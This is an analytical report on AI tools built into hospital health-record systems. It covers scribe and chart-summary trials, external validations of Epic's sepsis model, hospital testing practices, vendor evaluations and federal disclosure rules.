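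Scout's randomised trial separates the benefit of access to patient data from the benefit of being built into Epic better than either rollout does, because Scout was then still a web application that had the data but sat outside Epic. Between September and December 2025, 20 clinicians and other staff in seven specialties each worked through ten patient cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, found that the typical case took 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 without it, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). Senior physicians who did not know which method had produced each answer scored the answers about equally for accuracy and relevance, and rated those produced with Scout 0.84 points higher out of 10 for completeness. The participants thought they had performed slightly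 worse with Scout.

So a tool with access to the data can save time even in a separate window, at least when a researcher has told people to open it. A button in the chart should help most in ordinary work, when nobody tells clinicians to open the tool. Duke could have tested this by giving half of the newly eligible clinicians the web version and the other half the Epic version for a few months. Both groups would have had the same models and training.

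### Randomised trials of ambient documentation

Ambient documentation tools, or scribes, have stronger trial evidence than chart search. Three randomised trials of them have appeared since late 2025.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe named Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Both scribes connected to the health record and put their text into the physician's note, according to the registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*.

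In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), all 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin received Abridge in three waves. The researchers randomised the order of the waves, so clinicians still waiting served as the comparison group. Participants had to have Haiku, Epic's phone app. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke tried two scribes in turn. The paper identifies them only as product A and product B.

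| Trial | Scribe | Compared with | Change in time spent on notes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Nabla | Usual practice | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| UCLA | DAX Copilot | Usual practice | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Wisconsin | Abridge | Clinicians still waiting | −0.34 hours per 8-hour day (−0.43 to −0.25) |
| Duke | Product B | Product A | −3.19 minutes a day (−4.87 to −1.50) |

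The Wisconsin figure of about 20 minutes a day excludes the most extreme 0.5% of measurements, which Afshar and Baumann traced to the way they had adjusted Epic's timing data. A reduction in work outside working hours was less robust and was no longer statistically significant when they removed the top 3%.

The trials found clearer effects on how clinicians felt. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose, but not significantly, according to the study's conclusion, quoted by the medical news site Consultant360. At UCLA, physicians with either scribe reported less burnout than the control group, although burnout was a secondary outcome and every participant knew whether they had a scribe. At Duke, burnout did not differ meaningfully between the two products.

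None of these trials isolates the effect of building AI into the patient record. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials compared clinicians who had an AI scribe connected to the record with clinicians who had no AI scribe, so the measured benefit combines the effects of the model, the product's design and the connection to Epic. The Duke trial compared two unnamed products, so outsiders cannot tell whether they differed in their connection to the record.

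In the trials, placement in the patient record did not alone guarantee use. UCLA physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. In Wisconsin, where clinicians had agreed in advance to use the tool, the median was 71% of notes. More frequent use also appears to increase the time saved. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that, in a study of five American hospitals over more than two years, clinicians who used a scribe in over half their visits saved the most time. However, researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user, and people who save the most time have the most reason to keep using a scribe.

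The AI scribe Abridge has been studied both as a separate app and as a tool built into the patient record. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* is an observational study of clinicians at the University of Chicago who recorded visits with Abridge in a phone app and then transferred the notes to the record. The Wisconsin trial tested the built-in form. The two studies differ in their clinicians, methods and versions of Abridge, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of connecting the scribe to the record.

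Hospitals' buying habits help explain why no one has compared scribes built into the patient record with separate ones. A pilot that leaves out separate tools can't show how well doctors would have done with one. Vanderbilt University Medical Center looked mainly at scribes that integrated with its record before it chose DAX to pilot, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*.

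### Epic's scribe against an outside one

No published trial appears to compare Epic's own scribe with an outside product. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found that Abridge and DAX dominate the research on scribes. Other companies make both tools, so most of what researchers know about AI inside Epic concerns outside products.

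Epic's scribe is newer, and the evidence for it comes mainly from early customers. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports that OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, was the first in mainland Europe to adopt it. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* reports that clinicians at John Muir Health in California save 34 minutes a day on notes, well above the Wisconsin estimate. However, Epic chose which customer to feature, and it credits the saving to "AI charting with ambient listening technology", which could also describe another company's scribe.

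Two registered trials will test AI chart summarisers, each against a control group without the tool. UCLA's trial tests Epic's summariser, the *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. The other, listed in Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden*, tests a summariser from an outside company, Evidently. Each trial can establish whether its product is better than having no summariser, but a hospital choosing between the two would have to compare results from different clinicians.

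A head-to-head trial would also have to account for the order in which physicians try the tools. Webb, Chu and Turer had emergency physicians try DAX and a second scribe over six weeks. DAX got higher ratings, but after adjusting for the order of use, the researchers concluded that the difference owed more to which tool a physician had tried first. If that holds elsewhere, a feature already in the record when a doctor first tries AI has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

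An easier approach is to remove placement from the comparison. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, researchers gave residents pairs of summaries of the same hospital stay, one by a physician and one by a language model, without revealing which was which. Across 100 admissions, the residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Since both summaries reached the residents in the same way, the difference must come from the text. The result reflects the model's writing, but not whether a busy doctor would open the summary.

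### Drafted replies to patients

AI-drafted replies are a good test of AI built into patient records, because most hospitals that use AI for this task get it only from their record vendor. Two 2024 studies in *JAMA Network Open* examined drafts that appeared in the Epic inbox where clinicians already answered messages.

Patricia Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, the clinicians used the AI-drafted replies about 20% of the time. They spent no less time on their replies but reported lower workload and less exhaustion. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians at UC San Diego who had the drafts with others who did not. Those with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading messages and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, with no significant change in the time they took to reply.

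The Stanford clinicians ignored most of the drafts, even though the reply window is about the best place to put them. Both studies used models from 2023, and more clinicians would probably accept drafts from today's models. Neither study randomised participants or included an outside product. Epic advertises time savings for nurses at Mayo Clinic, whose messages may be more routine than those physicians handle.

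Stanford has also tried delivering drafts outside the record. In a ten-week pilot on a ward staffed by 11 physicians, the software summarized each patient's hospital stay. The physicians received the summaries by email overnight, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget. Nearly a third of them believed they had saved more than 15 minutes. Burnout fell overall, much as it had with the drafts in the Epic inbox, so the relief may not depend on where the text appears, though the pilot had too few physicians to establish this.

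### What it takes for a hospital to build its own

Hospitals designed Scout and ChatEHR themselves and rented the models, so neither product fits neatly into the categories of native feature, third-party tool or standalone tool.

Model fees are now a small part of the cost. Duke paid about $131,000 in model fees over the 11 months. Its median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August, and to $0.09 by September. Part of the saving came from removing the "all history" shortcut, because searching a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month for the models behind ChatEHR's chat screen, or $0.16 a query.

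Staff time cost far more. Stanford began with a test environment in April 2023 and reached a full rollout 29 months later. Its paper has 57 authors, including software engineers, data scientists and practising doctors. Duke's security review alone ran from January to April 2026. The reviewers found, among other things, that the web version relied entirely on Epic to control who could see which patient's records. Two more bodies then had to approve the tool.

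A hospital that builds its own tool also has to find the tool's mistakes itself. In April 2026, Duke clinicians testing a discharge summary noticed that the model sometimes misread a dose written out in words and added the numbers incorrectly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such instructions could spot the error. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and do no dose calculations, first for that task and later for all of Scout. A hospital using Epic's summariser would have to report the error to Epic and wait for a fix.

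Clinicians can save a Scout prompt for reuse, and they had used 752 saved prompts by August. Duke requires more testing as a prompt spreads. At first the only checks are the author's own, but a prompt approved for use across the health system undergoes continuing automated audits. Only two prompts had reached that stage.

It is hard to establish whether the investment pays off. Stanford estimates that the chat screen saves time worth $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves 10 minutes. Gao and colleagues measured a saving of about 3.6 minutes per case with Scout. At that rate, Stanford's figure would be closer to $0.8 million, before subtracting staff costs. Stanford expects larger gains from fixed automated tasks, especially one that frees beds by finding patients who could move to a less intensive unit. It estimates that this task adds $2.4 million to $3.3 million a year in revenue.

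Hospitals build their own tools for different reasons. Penn Medicine started building Chart Hero because the summarisers then on sale produced only fixed summaries, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). At a European university hospital, Griot and colleagues connected Epic to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, running on the hospital's own computers, so the hospital depends on neither a cloud host nor a model developer's service.

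Dependence on the record system still affects speed. ChatEHR has to assemble a patient's data through FHIR before the model can start. For the most complicated records, this step accounts for over 95% of the wait, which can reach 50 seconds. Scout's median response time was 39.9 seconds. Doctors at NYU Langone don't have this wait when a summary is already in the chart they open.

Few hospitals have a data-science team like Duke's or Stanford's. Smaller hospitals may be able to use Scout, since the Duke Institute for Health Innovation is looking for other health systems to pilot it. Scout would be a third-party tool for these hospitals, and each would still need to connect it to its own patient record system and review its security.

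### What usage logs contain, and who holds them

Because Duke runs Scout, it can see every prompt, answer and citation, along with the cost and any feedback. Yeh and colleagues could therefore study how people used Scout. Summaries made up 40.4% of tasks, and 92.5% were for direct patient care. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked for drafts more often than doctors did, and residents used it for research more than any other group. If Duke finds a faulty prompt, it can look up who ran it and on which patients.

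Even logs this complete don't record whether a doctor acted on an answer or noticed an error in it. Users rated only 4.2% of Scout's answers during the pilot, and about 5% of ChatEHR's users leave feedback.

Finding out what a doctor corrected in a commercial scribe's draft requires logs from two systems. At St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, the scribe's software held the transcripts and uncorrected drafts, while the hospital's record held the final notes (*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*). Vendors are well placed to study editing within their own software. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) used editing data from 1,295 clinicians, far more than in any of the trials. Some of the researchers work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe.

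Afshar and Baumann had to combine their own surveys with data from Epic and Abridge. They had no control over updates to Abridge and received no notice of them, so the scribe they tested in week 15 might have differed from the one they tested in week 2. They could only watch for sudden changes in clinicians' working patterns and then investigate.

Measurements of working time usually come from the record system, whoever made the AI. UCLA's trial of Epic's summariser will measure time using Caboodle, Epic's data warehouse, and Signal, its tool for reporting how clinicians use the software. Epic's logs can track one of its own summaries from when it appears to when the doctor signs the subsequent note. Abridge or OpenAI would need the hospital's help to track its own product through to the signed note.

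## Independent tests of AI delivered through a platform

Only Epic's staff, the hospitals that license its chart summariser, and researchers who work with one of those hospitals can test the summariser. The same restriction applied to Epic's older sepsis prediction score, which hundreds of hospitals were using before anyone independent of the company published a full test. Researchers have since examined that score more closely than any other AI feature built into a patient record.

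### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 using data already in the patient's record. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

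Epic's sepsis model came as part of its record system, and 170 Epic customers used it by June 2021. Researchers elsewhere had published more than 1,800 studies of AI for predicting sepsis, but none of those models came into wide use. *Bending the patient safety curve* attributes the spread of Epic's model to convenience, since hospitals already had the software that contained it. Payments may also have helped. An investigation by the news site STAT, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms.

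One of them was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its committee on machine learning, learned that the hospital had a licence for a model nobody independent had validated. Singh and colleagues compared its scores with what happened to the patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The published totals work out as follows:

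| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three common measures of a warning system come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%.
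- Positive predictive value is the share of alerted patients who had sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have to check about eight alerted patients to find one case.

All three depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Michigan's result was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.

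The alerts were also a burden, because the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. If doctors had rechecked a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have made 109 checks to find each case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

In the same study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. That is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, though some accounts misread it as 7% of those treated late. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time, which leaves roughly 680 whom it missed and doctors treated late. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients treated late, which is still a poor result for nearly 7,000 alerts.

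Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, and billing habits differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to recognise sepsis that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh added in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

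### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low, and better suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients than to ward doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The threshold objection partly answers the criticism about the number of alerts. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUC would have been the same. The tuning objection is stronger, and Epic built its next version around it.

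Epic also cited results from Prisma Health, in South Carolina. In June 2021 it reported a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients there, and in July it gave Becker's a figure of 22%. These may be the absolute and relative reductions for the same result. A model with a modest AUC can still save lives if its alerts lead staff to check patients sooner, and the Michigan study did not measure deaths.

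Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula on their own systems and that its customer website held the accuracy figures. Non-customers could see neither. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Five years later, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) still cites Epic's own accuracy figures from pages that only people at customer institutions can open.

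Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of five Epic models:

| What the model predicts | AUC from Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |

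The deterioration model did about as well as Epic reported, and the readmission model fell only slightly short. Some of the comparisons also put Epic at a disadvantage, because two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients. The third, of adults aged 65 or over in general, found an AUC of 0.82. Averages also hide large differences between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

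### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis published in 2016. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. In a statement reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That is consistent with the age of the training data, but Epic released the first version about two years after Sepsis-3 was published.

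Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. These results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, which the researchers knew only from a video call with two people at Epic.

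To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on the score until one is available.

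Staff in this study could see the alerts, and a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert might have contributed to the diagnosis it predicted. Sepsis rates stayed level after the new version went live, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Tufts Medicine, in Boston, avoided the problem by running the new version with its scores hidden from staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, then analysed the same 31,951 hospitalisations in different ways. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one peak score per patient, but 0.62 when they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It fell to 0.53 when they also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their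 staff, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

The hourly analysis is closer to what a nurse experiences, and it found 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the per-patient analysis. The per-patient method makes the model look better partly because people without sepsis go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Tufts had not retrained the model, though, and Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged individual scores over the next four or 12 hours. A vendor and a critic could quote accurate AUCs for this software that differ by more than 20 points.

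In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such model silently on their own patients before staff rely on it. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* paper by Paige Nong and colleagues on the American Hospital Association's 2023 national survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked for bias, such as more frequent errors for one group of patients.

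A brief from ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, gives much higher figures for 2024, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. These overstate the increase in testing because they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after they went live.

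In 2024, only about 3% of respondents said their hospital had evaluated none of its models for accuracy, and another 15% did not know. If a hospital's IT expert doesn't know of any test, doctors on the wards probably don't either. Nong and colleagues warned that hospitals may overstate their testing.

Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is probably because building and testing take the same skills. About a quarter of hospitals with predictive AI got all of it from their health-record vendor.

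The federal brief compares hospitals by record vendor, but not by who built their models. Among users of Epic, the market leader, 80% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals, even though Epic's customers rely the most on their vendor's models. Epic's customers are also larger on average, more often belong to a hospital system and more often build some models themselves, all of which are associated with more testing. Epic may also have made testing easier by releasing seismometer, a free tool for checking models on local data, in 2024.

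The widest gap is between hospitals that belong to a system, 76% of which tested for accuracy, and independent hospitals, 41% of which did. These figures don't show which tools a hospital tested. A hospital that tested the three models it built but did not test the one it got from Epic would truthfully answer that it tested "most" of its models.

Hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were not the quickest to adopt generative AI. In the 2024 survey data that Everson and colleagues analysed, 40% of hospitals that checked most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them afterwards already used generative AI in the electronic health record, compared with 61% of hospitals that did only one of the three. The more careful hospitals may have been waiting until they knew how to test it.

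### Why a test of the language model does not test the product

A hospital can check a sepsis score against a diagnosis that appears later in the record. The record contains no comparable answer for a chart summary, so somebody has to read the chart and judge what the summary left out. Published tests of the underlying language model are easier, since anyone with an account can run them, but they don't replace this review.

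Testing a model on its own can overestimate the safety of a product built on it. Suppose a patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a specialist's letter from four years ago. A researcher pastes the whole chart into GPT-4 through the developer's interface, and the model reports the allergy every time. The hospital's summary tool runs on the same model but retrieves only the last 20 notes, which don't include the letter, so it never reports the allergy. Such a test can also underestimate a product's safety. If the vendor always adds the coded allergy list to the input, the product will be safer than the model alone.

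The vendor's hidden instructions matter as much as the records retrieved. An instruction to keep the summary under 150 words forces the model to leave something out, and an instruction to list only "active problems" may lead it to omit an old reaction to an anaesthetic. The screen layout matters too, because a doctor may never see a correct warning if it is in a panel that has to be clicked open.

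An AI product can change overnight. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The researchers in the Wisconsin trial of Abridge's scribe had this problem. A hospital could rerun a fixed set of test charts every week to look for changes, but detecting small changes takes many charts. If a summariser leaves out an allergy in 2% of cases and an update doubles that to 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 summaries from before the update and 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, a clinician would need more than 360 hours to read them all, and this would test for only one kind of error in one product.

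### What different kinds of access reveal

How much a tester can find depends on what the companies in the chain let them see.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface: sending text to the bare model | Anyone with a developer account | General weaknesses, such as misreading doses; differences between named versions | Everything the platform adds, including its instructions and choice of records |
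| Product-level access: using the feature as clinicians receive it | Customer hospitals and their research partners | Omissions from any cause; differences between hospitals' settings | Why an error happened; whether clinicians catch it |
| Real-use logs: actual requests, outputs and edits | The platform vendor or tool maker, and sometimes the hospital | Rare failures; sudden changes; how often staff correct the text | Errors that nobody noticed, unless someone also checks the chart |
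| Internals: weights, training data, instructions, update history | The model developer and platform vendor, each for its own part | Causes; whether test questions were in the training data; behaviour that ordinary requests do not bring out | Effects on patients |

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send requests and read answers will miss faults they could find with access to the weights and training documents. The argument is most persuasive for deliberate misuse and for rare or hidden behaviour. For everyday failures in a hospital, access to the product probably matters more. The Michigan team needed only the scores and the patients' outcomes to find that the sepsis model was weak.

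Hospitals have tested the second version of the sepsis score in the same way as the first, even though it is far more complex. An editorial published with the Michigan study had predicted that more complex models might put "insurmountable barriers" in the way of local validation. That has not happened for sepsis scores, but the prediction seems more plausible for generative tools, where a person must spend time checking each output and the hospital may not see the instructions behind it.

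### OpenAI's physician ratings

OpenAI has more access to its own product than any outside tester. Before launching the connection between ChatGPT and Epic, it had physicians evaluate answers based on patient records in 27 clinical uses, such as medication review and handover summaries. OpenAI reported that 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe".

The remaining 0.9% is about 39 ratings (38 to 41, allowing for rounding). OpenAI's announcement does not define "safe" or describe what was wrong in those cases, so an unsafe rating could mean anything from a fatal dose to a missing reminder to book a blood test.

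The figure counts ratings, and several physicians may have rated the same answer. If three physicians rated each answer, there were about 1,450 answers. The 39 unsafe ratings might then come from 13 answers that all three rated unsafe, or from 39 answers that only one did. The share of answers that at least one physician rated unsafe could therefore be between 0.9% and 2.7%.

An average over 27 uses can also hide a high rate of unsafe ratings in one of them. If the ratings were divided equally, each use would have about 162. The 39 unsafe ratings could be spread evenly, with one or two per use. But if all 39 were for medication review, about a quarter of the ratings for that use would be unsafe, and the overall figure would still be 99.1%.

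A sample of this size also cannot rule out rare but serious failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 65% chance of not appearing in a sample of 4,363. A large health system whose staff asked 2,000 questions a day would see that failure about once every five days.

The biggest gap is that OpenAI gave no comparable rate for unaided doctors or for a rival product. Doctors who read a chart in a hurry also miss things, so a tool that is unsafe 0.9% of the time might be an improvement on them. OpenAI also did not specify in its announcement whether the physicians could see the full chart, and without it they could not have noticed an omission. In a separate test on large US healthcare datasets, more than 93% of answers for each of five data sources had "good" or better accuracy.

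OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing its definition of "safe", the results for each use and the 39 or so failures with patients' details removed. Hospitals that have the connection can run their own test, but independent researchers cannot unless they work with one of those hospitals.

### Monitoring by capability

Checking every AI feature separately soon becomes unmanageable. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with any AI reported about nine uses each in 2025. A single language model can be behind several of those uses. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups the checks by what the model is doing, such as summarising, translating or extracting data.

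In one example, a hospital uses the same model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to show a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input passes a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tools at once. Pooling also helps with sample size, since three tools produce 1,100 summaries sooner than one does.

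For the daily work, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and pass doubtful ones to a person, though the screening model needs testing too. They acknowledge that nobody has yet drawn up a full list of capabilities or agreed how many errors should trigger action, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need separate checks.

A hospital that gets its tools through a platform can group them by model only if it knows which model each one uses, and vendors often do not tell it. Pooling results by model can also hide a fault in one product. If a badly written instruction makes one tool leave out allergies in 5% of summaries, while two others using the same model do so in 0.5%, the combined rate for equal numbers of summaries is 2%. The hospital could mistake this for a mild weakness in the model, when the fault is in one vendor's instruction. It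 therefore needs results for each tool as well as pooled results for each model.

Kellogg and colleagues would eventually like hospitals that use the same models to share what they find. The hospitals would not have to share patients' data or the models, but they would have to log their use of AI in a standard way. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days.

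### Permission to test and publish

Even a hospital that finds a fault in its software may not be free to describe it. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and large vendors of health record software, and all but one had clauses that could stop customers from disclosing problems with the software. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A 2020 federal rule carrying out the act bars vendors of certified record software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience of using it.

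The rule has exceptions that matter for AI. Vendors can still protect parts of the software that users do not see, which probably include the hidden instructions in a summary tool. They can also limit how much of the screen customers reproduce, and restrict discussion of products being tested before release, which may include a feature on trial at a few early sites. The rule applies only to vendors in the certification programme, so it does not bind a company that just supplies a language model.

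Contracts do not seem to have been the main obstacle to independent tests of Epic's predictive models. Patel and colleagues found 22 published validations, many of them unflattering, and they name Epic throughout. It is harder to know about tests that hospitals never published. Even published tests can be of limited use if they do not name the products, as with the Duke comparison of two AI scribes.

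Researchers who test language models directly face a different risk, which is that the developer can close their accounts. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, although a safety tester may need to do exactly that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A developer might reasonably fear that people would pass off misuse as research, so the proposal allows universities or other independent bodies to vet researchers, or an independent reviewer to hear appeals against suspensions.

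A safe harbour would help someone testing GPT-4 or Claude through its public interface, but it would do little for someone testing a summariser inside Epic's health record system, who has no account to lose. For built-in features, a safe harbour would have to provide access as well as protection, for example through a test copy of the system with synthetic patients and the AI features switched on. Researchers would also need to know which version they had tested and be free to name it. Synthetic charts are tidier than real ones, so these tests would complement tests at hospitals but could not replace them.

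### Objections to relying on hospitals

Most of this work currently falls to hospitals, and there is good reason for some of it to stay there. The sepsis model's results varied so much between sites that no one could have used a central test to predict its performance at a particular hospital, and only the hospital can choose a threshold that its staff can cope with. Conditions also change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found that an algorithm that predicts cancer patients' risk of death had become 7 percentage points less accurate during the same period.

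But many hospitals have little reason or ability to test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and colleagues suggest some hospitals skip testing because of the cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody requires it. Nong wants policymakers to make sure that every hospital can evaluate the models it uses. Otherwise the hospitals least able to test will be using tools that vendors developed on very different patients. Singh concludes from the sepsis case that clinical software needs more regulation. He also thinks Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because Epic sells its own tools while controlling which outside tools can run in its software.

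Small hospitals see too few patients, a problem that training and money cannot fix. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year might have 30 cases of sepsis. If the model caught 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%. The same hospital, with 5,000 encounters a year including emergency visits, would take seven years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for retraining.

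Small hospitals could overcome this by testing together. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used the same definitions, each analysed its own data, and they combined the results without exchanging patient records. A group of 20 rural hospitals could do the same if someone paid for the analysts. Epic would be an obvious candidate, since it already supplies the model to all its customers. If Epic did pay, the hospitals would need to make sure that it did not also choose which results to publish.

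## Rules on what vendors must disclose about built-in AI

A hospital that cannot test its vendor's AI can still ask the vendor how the AI works and how well it performs. Since January 2025, federal rules have required health record vendors to have this information available for the predictive tools they supply. In October 2026, the government decided to end this requirement on 28 December.

### Why vendors seek a voluntary certificate

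The requirement is part of a certification programme. The federal office for health information technology, known for a time as ASTP/ONC and now again as ONC, sets criteria for record software, such as the ability to share a patient's data through the FHIR standard. ONC-authorised laboratories and certification bodies check products against the criteria. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) explains that the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals to switch from paper records, allows the office to run only a programme that vendors join voluntarily.

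In practice, hospitals need certified software to protect their Medicare income. If a hospital fails to show Medicare that it makes meaningful use of such software, it loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its payment rates. A hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care and expects a 3% increase would lose $2.25 million. Doctors' Medicare payments also depend partly on using certified software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it, according to the National Law Review.

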